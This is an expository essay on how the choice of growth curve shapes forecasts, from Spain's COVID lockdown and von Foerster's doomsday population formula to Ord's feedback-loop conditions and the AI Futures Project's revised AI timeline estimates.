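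Logistic and Gompertz curves always level off, so they leave out the possibility that a lockdown slows an epidemic without stopping it. In Spain, reasoning from the theory of contagion gave a wider range of plausible futures than a fitted S-curve would have. The wider range was better, because a forecaster who saw the bend and assumed a peak would have been too confident.

Better data would have helped only partly. When Castro and colleagues fitted their model to simulated counts without noise, the projected paths still spread widely. The fit did correctly indicate that control was unlikely, giving it only a 3 per cent chance in an epidemic that the lockdown had failed to control. The method also assumed that the counts contained errors of unknown size, so the test does not show how well a forecaster could do knowing that the counts were exact.

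Even after Spain's peak, a model fitted to data up to 9 May could only place the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 within a range of about three months, centred on the end of October. By late October Spain was in a second wave. The model could not have predicted a second wave because it assumed that people would keep entering and leaving confinement at the same rates.

### World population

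Von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot proposed a cause for the growth in their 1960 curve for world population, which becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. They argued that in most species, a larger population means more competition and slower growth per head. Because people can communicate and form coalitions, they thought a larger human population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and so grow faster per head.

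They wrote the growth rate per head as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population, and estimated a₀ and k from the historical record. The resulting rule is dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), and its solution is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. They gave the date of infinity, 2026.87, a margin of 5.5 years either way. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite and used the equation to make his point in an attention-getting way.

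The next table compares the formula with modern estimates of world population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the population was above the curve. *Papers on World Population* lists Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead in 1994, but IBTimes UK says it fell behind slightly earlier. The formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, within about 1 per cent of common estimates, so whether the population was still ahead that year depends on which estimate one uses.

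Comparing growth rates instead of totals would have revealed the problem much earlier. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it rises from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990. The actual rate peaked at about 2 per cent in the late 1960s and then declined. By then the population had grown faster than the formula required, so its total stayed above the formula's for more than two decades. A forecast can therefore match the totals for years after its causal rule has stopped working.

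Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, explains what the three researchers had missed. The population was growing faster because medicine, hygiene and food production were reducing deaths, not because people were having more children. As more children survived, families chose to have fewer, especially as contraception and city life spread. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

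Even in 1960, considering births and deaths separately would have shown a limit to how long the hyperbola could hold. There were then about 35 births a year for every thousand people, so the population could have grown by at most 3.5 per cent a year even if nobody had died. The formula's growth rate passes 3.5 per cent in 1998, so the formula had to fail by then unless the birth rate rose. This argument does not require anyone to foresee contraception or urbanisation, and it uses figures that demographers had collected separately from the population totals.

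The theory of coalitions set no such limit. It gave a reason for growth per head to rise with population, but it did not determine how fast. The researchers chose the power law and estimated its exponent from the same 24 figures they wanted to explain. Many other rising functions would have been just as consistent with cooperation, including some with no vertical asymptote. Even among hyperbolic curves, the date is less certain than the stated margin suggests. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve with a slightly different exponent, which reaches infinity around 2100, also fits reasonably well.

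### Kurzweil's route to a double exponential

For technology there is nothing like a register of births and deaths, so theorists have to assume how knowledge produces more knowledge. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil starts with two assumptions. The power of computers, V, is proportional to the knowledge of how to build them, W, and this knowledge grows at a speed proportional to the power of computers:

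V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially. The feedback alone does not make it double-exponential.

Kurzweil then adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). If the growth of knowledge depends on resources multiplied by computing power, then

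dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t) × W

The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × (e^(c₄t) − 1)]

where W₀ is the starting value. The second exponential comes entirely from the assumption about resources. If spending on computing levelled off, the same equations would give an ordinary exponential from then on.

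The result also requires new knowledge to be exactly proportional to existing knowledge. Economists often assume instead that ideas become harder to find, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. If W in Kurzweil's last rate rule has an exponent of 0.9 rather than 1, the growth rate of knowledge follows a logistic curve. It rises almost exponentially at first, as in Kurzweil's version, but levels off at ten times the growth rate of resources, after which knowledge grows exponentially. With an exponent of 1.1, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date.

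These three versions can look alike early on, for the same reason that an exponential looks like the start of an S-curve. Using Kurzweil's theory to choose a curve therefore requires knowing an exponent that is no easier to measure than the shape of computing progress itself.

His second derivation has a similar weakness. He argues that the value of a network with n members is proportional to n × log(n), because each member gains a little whenever the network grows. Applying this to knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W × log(W), and again a double exponential. Bob Metcalfe had put the value at n², which would produce a hyperbola in the same argument. Kurzweil considers that figure too high, since doubling the size of the internet does not double its value to him. This is a sensible point about networks, but it is weak evidence about how fast knowledge of computer design grows. Kurzweil also defends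 his choice of n × log(n) by noting that past trends match a double exponential, so the derivation is not independent evidence for that curve.

### Feedback loops that get shorter

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a more explosive possibility in 1985. In Ord's retelling, computers double in speed every two years while humans design them. AI systems then take over the design work. The first doubling still takes two years, but afterwards the AI researchers run twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

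2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The tenth would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes, including the time to manufacture and install the new chips. Suppose instead that every generation of chips takes at least three months. The first four doublings then take 3.75 years, as before, but every later one takes three months. After ten years, computers would be about 500 million times as fast as at the start, and their speed would still be growing exponentially, with no vertical asymptote.

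Ord turns this into a general result. He divides progress into rounds of a feedback loop, in which AI systems help to build better ones, which then begin the next round. Round n takes a time Tₙ, which he calls the generation time, and increases ability by ΔAₙ. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞
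- the gains in ability add up to infinity, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … = ∞

Both are necessary because a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, can't add up to infinity, and an infinite number won't either if the gains shrink too fast.

Growth has a vertical asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total, so it is not enough for them to approach zero. If round n takes 2/n years, a thousand rounds take about 15 years and a million take about 29. The total keeps growing without limit, so there is no asymptote. If round n takes 2/n² years instead, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. The computer scientist Hans Moravec noticed this difference between linear and quadratic speed-ups in 1999.

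However large the gain from each round, ability cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the rounds shorten quickly enough. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies ability by 2^A, where A is its current level, and the length of round n falls as 1/n. Ability grows extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite at a finite date. In another, round n adds only 1/n to ability, but its length falls as 1/n^1.01, and this curve does have a vertical asymptote.

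The rule that gives a hyperbola in continuous time gives a double exponential when the generation time is fixed. This is why Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote much more likely than the continuous equations imply. He doubts that the generation time can approach zero. Some loops, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, take seconds, but they improve only part of the system and their gains would soon run out. Training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades.

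Ord describes one plausible path in four phases. Growth is first exponential at the pace of human research, then faster than exponential as automation shortens the loop. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off. A forecaster who fitted a single curve to the second phase could find good evidence for acceleration and still mispredict the two later phases.

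The doubling time can shrink even if the generation time stays the same. If every generation takes a year but the gains become larger, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without the curve having a vertical asymptote. The shorter doubling times in METR's record therefore cannot show whether Ord's first condition holds.

### How strong the AI research loop is

Researchers have used AI to find better training algorithms, write code for new AI systems and run experiments that improve them. These uses show that a feedback loop exists, but not that it is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

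Better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, which speeds up progress. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further doubling takes more work. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, it takes three months instead of two, and progress slows down. If it requires only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If each doubling then kept taking three-quarters as long as the one before, progress would become infinite after eight months.

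The outcome depends on s, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/s − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if s is above 1. For computer vision, Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The table shows what these values imply if the first doubling takes a month.

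| s | Each doubling compared with the last | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 per cent longer | Six doublings in the first year, then fewer each year |
| 1 | Same length | Twelve doublings every year |
| 1.4 | 18 per cent shorter | Infinite after 5.6 months |
| 2.4 | 33 per cent shorter | Infinite after 3 months |

The central estimate favours acceleration, but the range includes both slowing growth and a vertical asymptote. Epoch's central estimates in other fields also fall on both sides of 1, with 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for allocating resources) and 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Its preliminary analysis of language models gave a value at least as high as the one for vision.

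All these estimates come from research done by people. The vision estimate measures effort by the number of researchers and counts improvements in the efficiency of training, whereas the model requires improvements in the efficiency of running the systems. Researchers also had increasing computing power for experiments during those years. If that produced some of the gains, s would be lower with fixed hardware. On the other hand, the estimates cover only efficiency, and Eth and Davidson think that new abilities may have mattered more.

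They recognise that limited computing power and long training runs could hold back the loop, but suggest that more efficient algorithms would speed up experiments and training. In a 2026 analysis, Ord questions how far this could go. Training might become much shorter, but it would probably reach a minimum length, and then the date at which the model reaches infinity would no longer apply. Ord also warns that growth near the dividing line is extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI progress are rough. The estimates of s therefore make acceleration plausible but don't establish it, and the model's dates for reaching infinity are much less credible than the acceleration.

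### When the cause is unknown

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) offers a default for forecasters who don't trust any theory of AI progress. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects that people tend to expect this to happen just when they are making their forecast. For example, the United Nations has repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates would soon slow, but they have usually continued.

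Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process. An engineer could have estimated how fast a plane with a given type of jet engine can fly, and an economist could have judged whether anyone would pay for a faster one. When forecasters lack such knowledge, he recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that a process will continue for about as long as it already has.

The law follows from assuming that one comes across the process at a random moment in its life. If a trend is seven years old and will end within two, at least seven ninths of its life has passed. A random moment falls that late two times in nine, so the chance is 22 per cent. In general, the chance that a trend of age T lasts at least another x years is

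T/(T + x)

This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, and its median is another T years. Alexander treats AI as a seven-year trend that began in 2019, so the median is seven more years. The 95 per cent range runs from about nine weeks to 273 years, so the rule narrows the possibilities very little.

"About as long again" also has to mean the median, because a few trends last so long that the average of this distribution is infinite. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, a seven-year-old trend has an average remaining life of seven years, but the median is only 2.9 years and the trend has a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that it is unclear what a Pareto distribution means for AI.

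The answer also depends on the start date. Alexander mentions both 2017 and 2019, but someone could also start in 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition, or in 2024, when METR's doubling time shortened.

| Start of the trend | Median remaining life in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 13 per cent |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18 per cent |
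| 2019 | 7 years | 22 per cent |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50 per cent |

Each row covers a different trend. AI progress could continue for decades after the 2024 doubling time stopped holding. A forecaster must decide which kind of continuity matters before applying the law, which is close to choosing the curve in advance.

The assumption of a random moment is also hard to defend, because many more people chart a trend once it is famous than in its first year. Suppose the number of people making forecasts about AI doubles every year until the trend ends. At least three quarters of their forecasts then come from its last two years. Someone who treats their forecast as a random pick from all of these, rather than as made at a random date, would put the chance of the trend ending within two years at about 75 per cent instead of 22. Measuring the trend's age by the total money spent on it would have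 the same effect if spending doubled every year, because spending as much again would take only one more year, not seven.

Lindy's law does not consider why a trend might end. By 1960 the hyperbolic growth of the world population had lasted nearly 2,000 years, so under the law it had a 0.5 per cent chance of ending within a decade, yet it did. By 1975 the yearly doubling of components on a chip had lasted 16 years, so its chance of ending within five years was 24 per cent. Moore had a better reason to expect an end, because the unused space on the chip was shrinking. Two cases cannot refute a rule about probabilities, but both trends ended for reasons that people could have studied at the time.

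Lindy's law is most useful against someone who is sure, without giving a reason, that a trend is about to stop. It doesn't help to choose between an exponential and a double exponential, since the trend continues in both cases.

### When a theory narrows the choice

A causal argument narrows the choice of curves when it depends on something measured independently of the curve. The birth rate limited population growth in 1960, and the unused space on a chip limited Moore's third source of growth in 1975. Neither figure came from fitting the trend it limited. By contrast, von Foerster's team estimated the strength of cooperation from the population record, and Kurzweil chose a network effect partly because it produced the curve he already saw. Such theories can still be true, but they restate a prior, and a forecaster who treats the theory and the fitted curve as two pieces of evidence counts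 the same data twice.

For AI, the most useful separate measurement may be the length of the research loop. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. Such reports could show whether the loop is getting shorter and whether it is approaching a minimum.

A minimum length for each round would rule out infinite ability in a finite time, but it might not change the forecast for a particular milestone. Suppose the first round of the loop takes a year, each later round is 10 per cent shorter, and ability doubles every round. Without a minimum, ability becomes infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the two paths are identical for the first 9.2 years, during which ability grows about 17-million-fold, so any milestone that requires less growth than that arrives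 on the same date.

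## How the choice of curve moves the date of a milestone

People who ask for a forecast often want a date, such as the year in which AI systems will be able to replace a company's programmers. To get one, a forecaster runs the curve's formula backwards. If a quantity grows at a rate g today and must grow by a factor of M, the wait is

- on a straight line, (M − 1)/g
- on an exponential, ln(M)/g
- on a double exponential, (1/r) × ln(1 + r × ln(M)/g)

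where r is the rate at which the growth rate itself rises.

The accelerating quantity from the earlier example with noisy readings at first doubles once a year (g = 0.69) and has an r of about 0.1. For a target of twenty doublings, roughly a million-fold growth, ln(M)/g is 20. A plain exponential reaches the target in year 20, while the double exponential takes ln(3)/0.1, or 11 years.

| Target | Straight line | Exponential | Double exponential | Exponential fitted to the double exponential's first five years |
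|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings | Year 1,476 | Year 10 | Year 6.9 | Year 7.9 |
| 20 doublings | Year 1.5 million | Year 20 | Year 11.0 | Year 15.7 |
| 40 doublings | Year 1.6 trillion | Year 40 | Year 16.1 | Year 31.2 |

The last column shows a mistake that a careful person might make. Someone who has watched this quantity for five years could easily fit an exponential to the whole record, though they would not extrapolate at its opening rate. They would then expect twenty doublings to be 10.7 years away, when the true wait is 6 years. The same fit is only a year late for ten doublings, but 15 years late for forty.

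### Averaging over curves

Statistical software can put an interval around year 15.7, but that interval depends on the assumption that growth is exponential, as did Farmer and Lafond's ranges for technology costs. Taking more readings within the same five years would narrow the interval but leave it centered on the wrong date.

In 1995 the statistician Chris Chatfield pointed out that analysts search their data for a good model and then calculate its errors as if they had known the model beforehand, which makes their intervals too narrow. The same year, another statistician, David Draper, proposed treating the model as one more unknown. One of his examples was the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had to judge how rubber seals would behave at 31 degrees Fahrenheit from earlier launches at 53 degrees or warmer. Several curves could describe the earlier launches, and the launch decision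 depended on how those curves continued at lower temperatures.

Draper's remedy is to work out the forecast under each curve and weight it by the probability of that curve given the data:

P(date | data) = Σ P(date | curve, data) × P(curve | data)

The variance of the combined date is the average variance within each curve plus the variance between the curves' mean dates. Suppose the fitted exponential gives a mean date of year 15.7 and the double exponential gives year 11, each with a standard deviation of one year, and the two curves are equally probable. The combined standard deviation is then about 2.5 years, and the difference between the two mean dates accounts for 85 per cent of the variance.

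The average date is year 13.3, more than two standard deviations from either curve's date. A forecaster who reported only "year 13, give or take" would name a date that is unlikely whichever curve is right. Giving both dates with their probabilities is more useful.

If one of the candidates is an S-curve whose ceiling lies below the target, it never reaches the target, so the candidates have no average date. The probabilities of reaching the target by a given year can still be averaged. With 40 per cent on each of the two growth curves and 20 per cent on such an S-curve, the chance of reaching twenty doublings is about 39 per cent by year 13 and 80 per cent by year 18.

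### When the weights are mostly priors

Averaging over curves still requires choosing how much weight to give each one, and those weights depend on both the prior and the fit. After five years of noisy readings in the earlier worked example, the estimated bend was only 0.6 standard errors. A bend of z standard errors makes the data exp(z²/2) times as probable under the best-fitting accelerating curve as under the exponential. For z = 0.6 that factor is 1.2, which is almost no evidence of acceleration.

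Suppose a sceptic starts 80 per cent sure of the exponential and an enthusiast starts 80 per cent sure of the double exponential. After five years of data, the sceptic gives the double exponential a 23 per cent chance and the enthusiast gives it 83 per cent. Averaging the two curves' dates with these weights puts the milestone at year 14.6 for the sceptic and year 11.8 for the enthusiast. The data moved each date by less than two months, so the 2.8-year gap comes almost entirely from their priors.

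By year ten the bend would be about 3.1 standard errors from zero, which favours the double exponential by a factor of roughly 120. Even the sceptic would then be 97 per cent sure of it, but the milestone would be only a year away. A forecaster who spread the prior over many possible accelerations would learn more slowly, because this calculation compares the exponential with whichever acceleration fits best.

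Another year of data does not always narrow a range of dates. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told a reader that its uncertainty should fall on average, but that the range could widen if progress looked slower than expected, because the probability would spread over more distant years.

### Damped trends

Forecasting competitions offer a prior that does not depend on anyone's theory. Since 1982 Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run contests in which methods forecast the hidden final part of real series. One consistently strong method is the damped trend, which Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced in 1985. It forecasts h periods ahead with

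level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

where φ is a number slightly below 1, so that each period adds a little less than the one before. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, the damped trend had an average percentage error of 12.7, compared with 13.8 for the same method without damping.

This is good evidence that straight extrapolation tends to overshoot. But the competition's forecasts covered at most six years ahead for yearly series and 18 months for monthly ones. Most of the series were ordinary business, economic and population figures, and few doubled repeatedly.

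Testing forecasts over a short horizon may reveal little about when a milestone will be reached. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year, and a forecaster damps its growth rate so that it goes through φ doublings next year, φ² the year after, and so on. With φ = 0.98, the quantity reaches twenty doublings in year 26. With φ = 0.95, it levels off after 19 doublings and never reaches twenty. After six years the two forecasts differ only by a factor of 1.5, so a test then would do little to show which one dates the milestone correctly.

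Damping is therefore a sensible default for forecasting next year's sales, but for a technology that has already doubled many times, it is only one of the curves to consider. Expecting a slowdown can also lead to large errors, as it did in the energy scenarios that projected flat solar additions.

### One number in the AI Futures model

Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, are a good case study because the group has published its formulas, its critics' corrections and its changes of mind. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated the time horizon that a "superhuman coder" would need, and then how long METR's trend would take to reach it. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading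 AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

One parameter, d, describes how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon becomes. If the first doubling takes a time t₁, the second takes d × t₁, the third d² × t₁, and so on. The time for n doublings is

t₁ × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

The model uses effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra training computation. The formula also works for time as long as effective compute grows exponentially. Growth is exponential when d is 1. When d is below 1, the curve is a hyperbola, and the horizon becomes infinite after t₁/(1 − d).

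If the first doubling takes a year, twenty doublings take 8.8 years with d = 0.9, 10.1 years with d = 0.92, 20 years with d = 1 and 33 years with d = 1.05. The group used 0.9 in its first model and later moved its median to 0.92. With a first doubling of five months, that small change delays the vertical asymptote by about a year, from 50 months away to 62.5.

The original forecast averaged over three types of curve, with weights of 45 per cent on accelerating growth, 45 per cent on exponential growth and 10 per cent on slowing growth. The forecasters chose these weights by judgement.

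In a June 2025 critique, a computational physicist who writes as titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data to show how little the data constrained the forecast. Both curves fitted closely, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also objected that the date of the asymptote, t₁/(1 − d), does not depend on the starting horizon. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the horizon would still become infinite on the same day.

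In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Lifland and his colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think the horizon doubles more easily when systems are already more capable. This fixes the example of a 15-nanosecond starting horizon, which is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. With d = 0.9 and a doubling time of five months at 15 minutes, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would be about 18 years and the asymptote about 180 years away. But it also shows how heavily the forecast relies on a fixed link between horizon and doubling time, which the data barely test.

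titotal had also run the model backwards and found that it matched the past poorly. The group traced much of this to a bug. The model includes a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which rises from 1.1 today to 8.5 with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code gave 3.06 where Lifland had intended 1.87. Correcting titotal's direct finds delayed the median date by nine months. With all the fixes, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The group paid both critics $500.

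The group defended its choice of curve and said it should have put more than 45 per cent on acceleration. It argued that a system better than people at everything would have an infinite horizon, and it also gave a reason to expect the curve to bend upward earlier. Very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas short ones require scattered pieces of knowledge, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than going from one minute to two. Lifland tested the formula against his own intuition by estimating how hard various doublings would be before he saw what his estimates implied. He found that the formula accelerates too much at short horizons, but the group kept it because they could not find an equally simple one that did better.

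The group agreed with titotal that many curves fit the record, and it did not regard the recent speed-up as strong evidence, so by its own account its belief in acceleration rests mostly on a prior. Readers who do not share that prior have little reason from the data to adopt the group's dates, though insisting on a plain exponential also relies on a prior.

### How far the date moves

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when an "automated coder" could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Its designers say that only some of the settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating curve with an exponential delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the exponential doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace, the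 date becomes 2030. The unresolved question of whether METR's trend shifted to a faster pace in 2024 therefore affects his forecast almost as much as the choice of curve.

The model is even more sensitive under other settings. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing d could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note offers a model with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures model's 33, on the grounds that complex models can overfit and depend more on their assumptions.

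In the first model, however, assumptions about research caused more error than the choice of curve. With median settings, the model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder under accelerating growth and September 2028 under exponential growth, a difference of 20 months. The new model gave December 2031. Most of the five-year delay came from how the new model represents research, including diminishing returns, a smaller boost from early AI assistants and a limited supply of computing power for experiments. Averaging over the first model's curves would not have corrected the error, because every curve shared the same mistakes.

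Lifland adjusted his forecast by hand to allow for such mistakes. His settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he put his own median at mid-2032, mainly because of possible errors in the model and shortages of data, and his 90th percentile at 2085. The correction is crude, but a similar adjustment to the earlier model's forecast had brought him closer to what he later believed.

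Since then the dates have come forward again.

| Forecast made | Whose forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First model, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| Later in 2025 | The same, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
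| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The April 2026 figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. The last change is larger than it looks because the milestones are not equally hard. A superhuman AI researcher would replace the human researchers as well as the programmers.

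In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement over the curvature of the time-horizon trend led to "vastly different predictions". They added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. Their forecast became a weighted mixture of all three methods.

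The choice of curve matters less when the forecast is based on uplift, because the milestone is closer. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, assumed that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and placed the automated coder at an uplift of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the wait would still be 18 months.

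But uplift is harder to measure. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives 33 months from a starting uplift of 1.2 and 13 months from 4, so the group has replaced much of its uncertainty about the curve with uncertainty about the starting value.

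All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him slightly more confident. This deserves less weight than agreement among three separate teams, because he supplied the settings for each method and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The same update put AI progress at about 70 to 90 per cent of the 2025 scenario's pace, depending on the measures and how one combines them. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of that pace and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. Grading progress against a scenario is useful because the scenario cannot change after the fact. However, it can't show which curve progress is following, since a steady exponential can keep up with an accelerating scenario for some time before it falls behind.

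Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress by much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

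A response to the new forecast, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warns that some people are overreacting. That seems fair, given the estimate's wide range. The revision may still prove right, but a forecast that can move by more than a year because of one new estimate of speed needed a wide interval both before and after the change.

### Giving dates that people can use

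Forecasters should give a date together with the curve and conditions they assumed. "The automated coder arrives in 2029" is much less informative than "2029 if each doubling gets easier, 2034 if the doubling time stays constant". Forecasters can fail to make their conditions clear as easily as their curves. Until August 2026, some members of the AI Futures group assumed that nobody would slow AI down on purpose, while the group's documentation implied the opposite. They now state that their dates assume the fastest technically feasible progress.

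It also helps to say beforehand what result would distinguish the rival curves. In the example with twenty doublings, the fitted exponential and the double exponential differ by a factor of 4.5 by year eight, three years before the milestone. That gap is about two standard errors, allowing for errors in both the fit and the new reading. Someone who writes down in year five what each curve implies for year eight cannot later decide that they had expected the result.

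Near-term predictions of this kind are useful because they can quickly be proved wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied that the time horizon would grow from about five hours to somewhat less than 20 by the end of 2026. About a month after making forecasts for the year, the researcher already considered those for software engineering much too conservative.

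In December 2025, Kokotajlo named some developments that would change his forecast. He would expect earlier dates if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later ones if it at most doubled. He also suspected that the recent speed-up came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain. If so, METR's trend should fall back towards its older pace. Continued rapid growth would count against that explanation. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's prediction specific enough to test, considers what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for it to come true, and puts the chance of that at around 6 per cent.

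The best date to plan for also depends on the losses from being ready too early or too late. If each year of being early causes a loss of E and each year of being late causes a loss of L, the expected loss is lowest when the planned date is the one by which the milestone has an E/(E + L) chance of having arrived. If L is nine times E, that is the date with a 10 per cent chance.

Those dates are year 10.8 for the sceptic and year 9.8 for the enthusiast. Their disagreement about the curve therefore shifts their preparation by only one year, although their average dates were 2.8 years apart. Someone who considered only the fitted exponential would wait until year 14.4, more than three years after the double exponential had reached the target.

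titotal recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that would backfire if the forecast proved badly wrong. The AI Futures group agrees, but Lifland objects that such advice is hard to follow without probabilities. Spreading the chance of advanced AI evenly over the next thousand years and giving some weight to the short timelines of AI companies' staff are both ways of being very uncertain, and they call for different plans.

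His example is a person deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. If advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving before graduation, going may still be worthwhile. If an accelerating curve raises that chance to 50 per cent, it may not be. The student has to decide before there is enough data to tell which curve is right.
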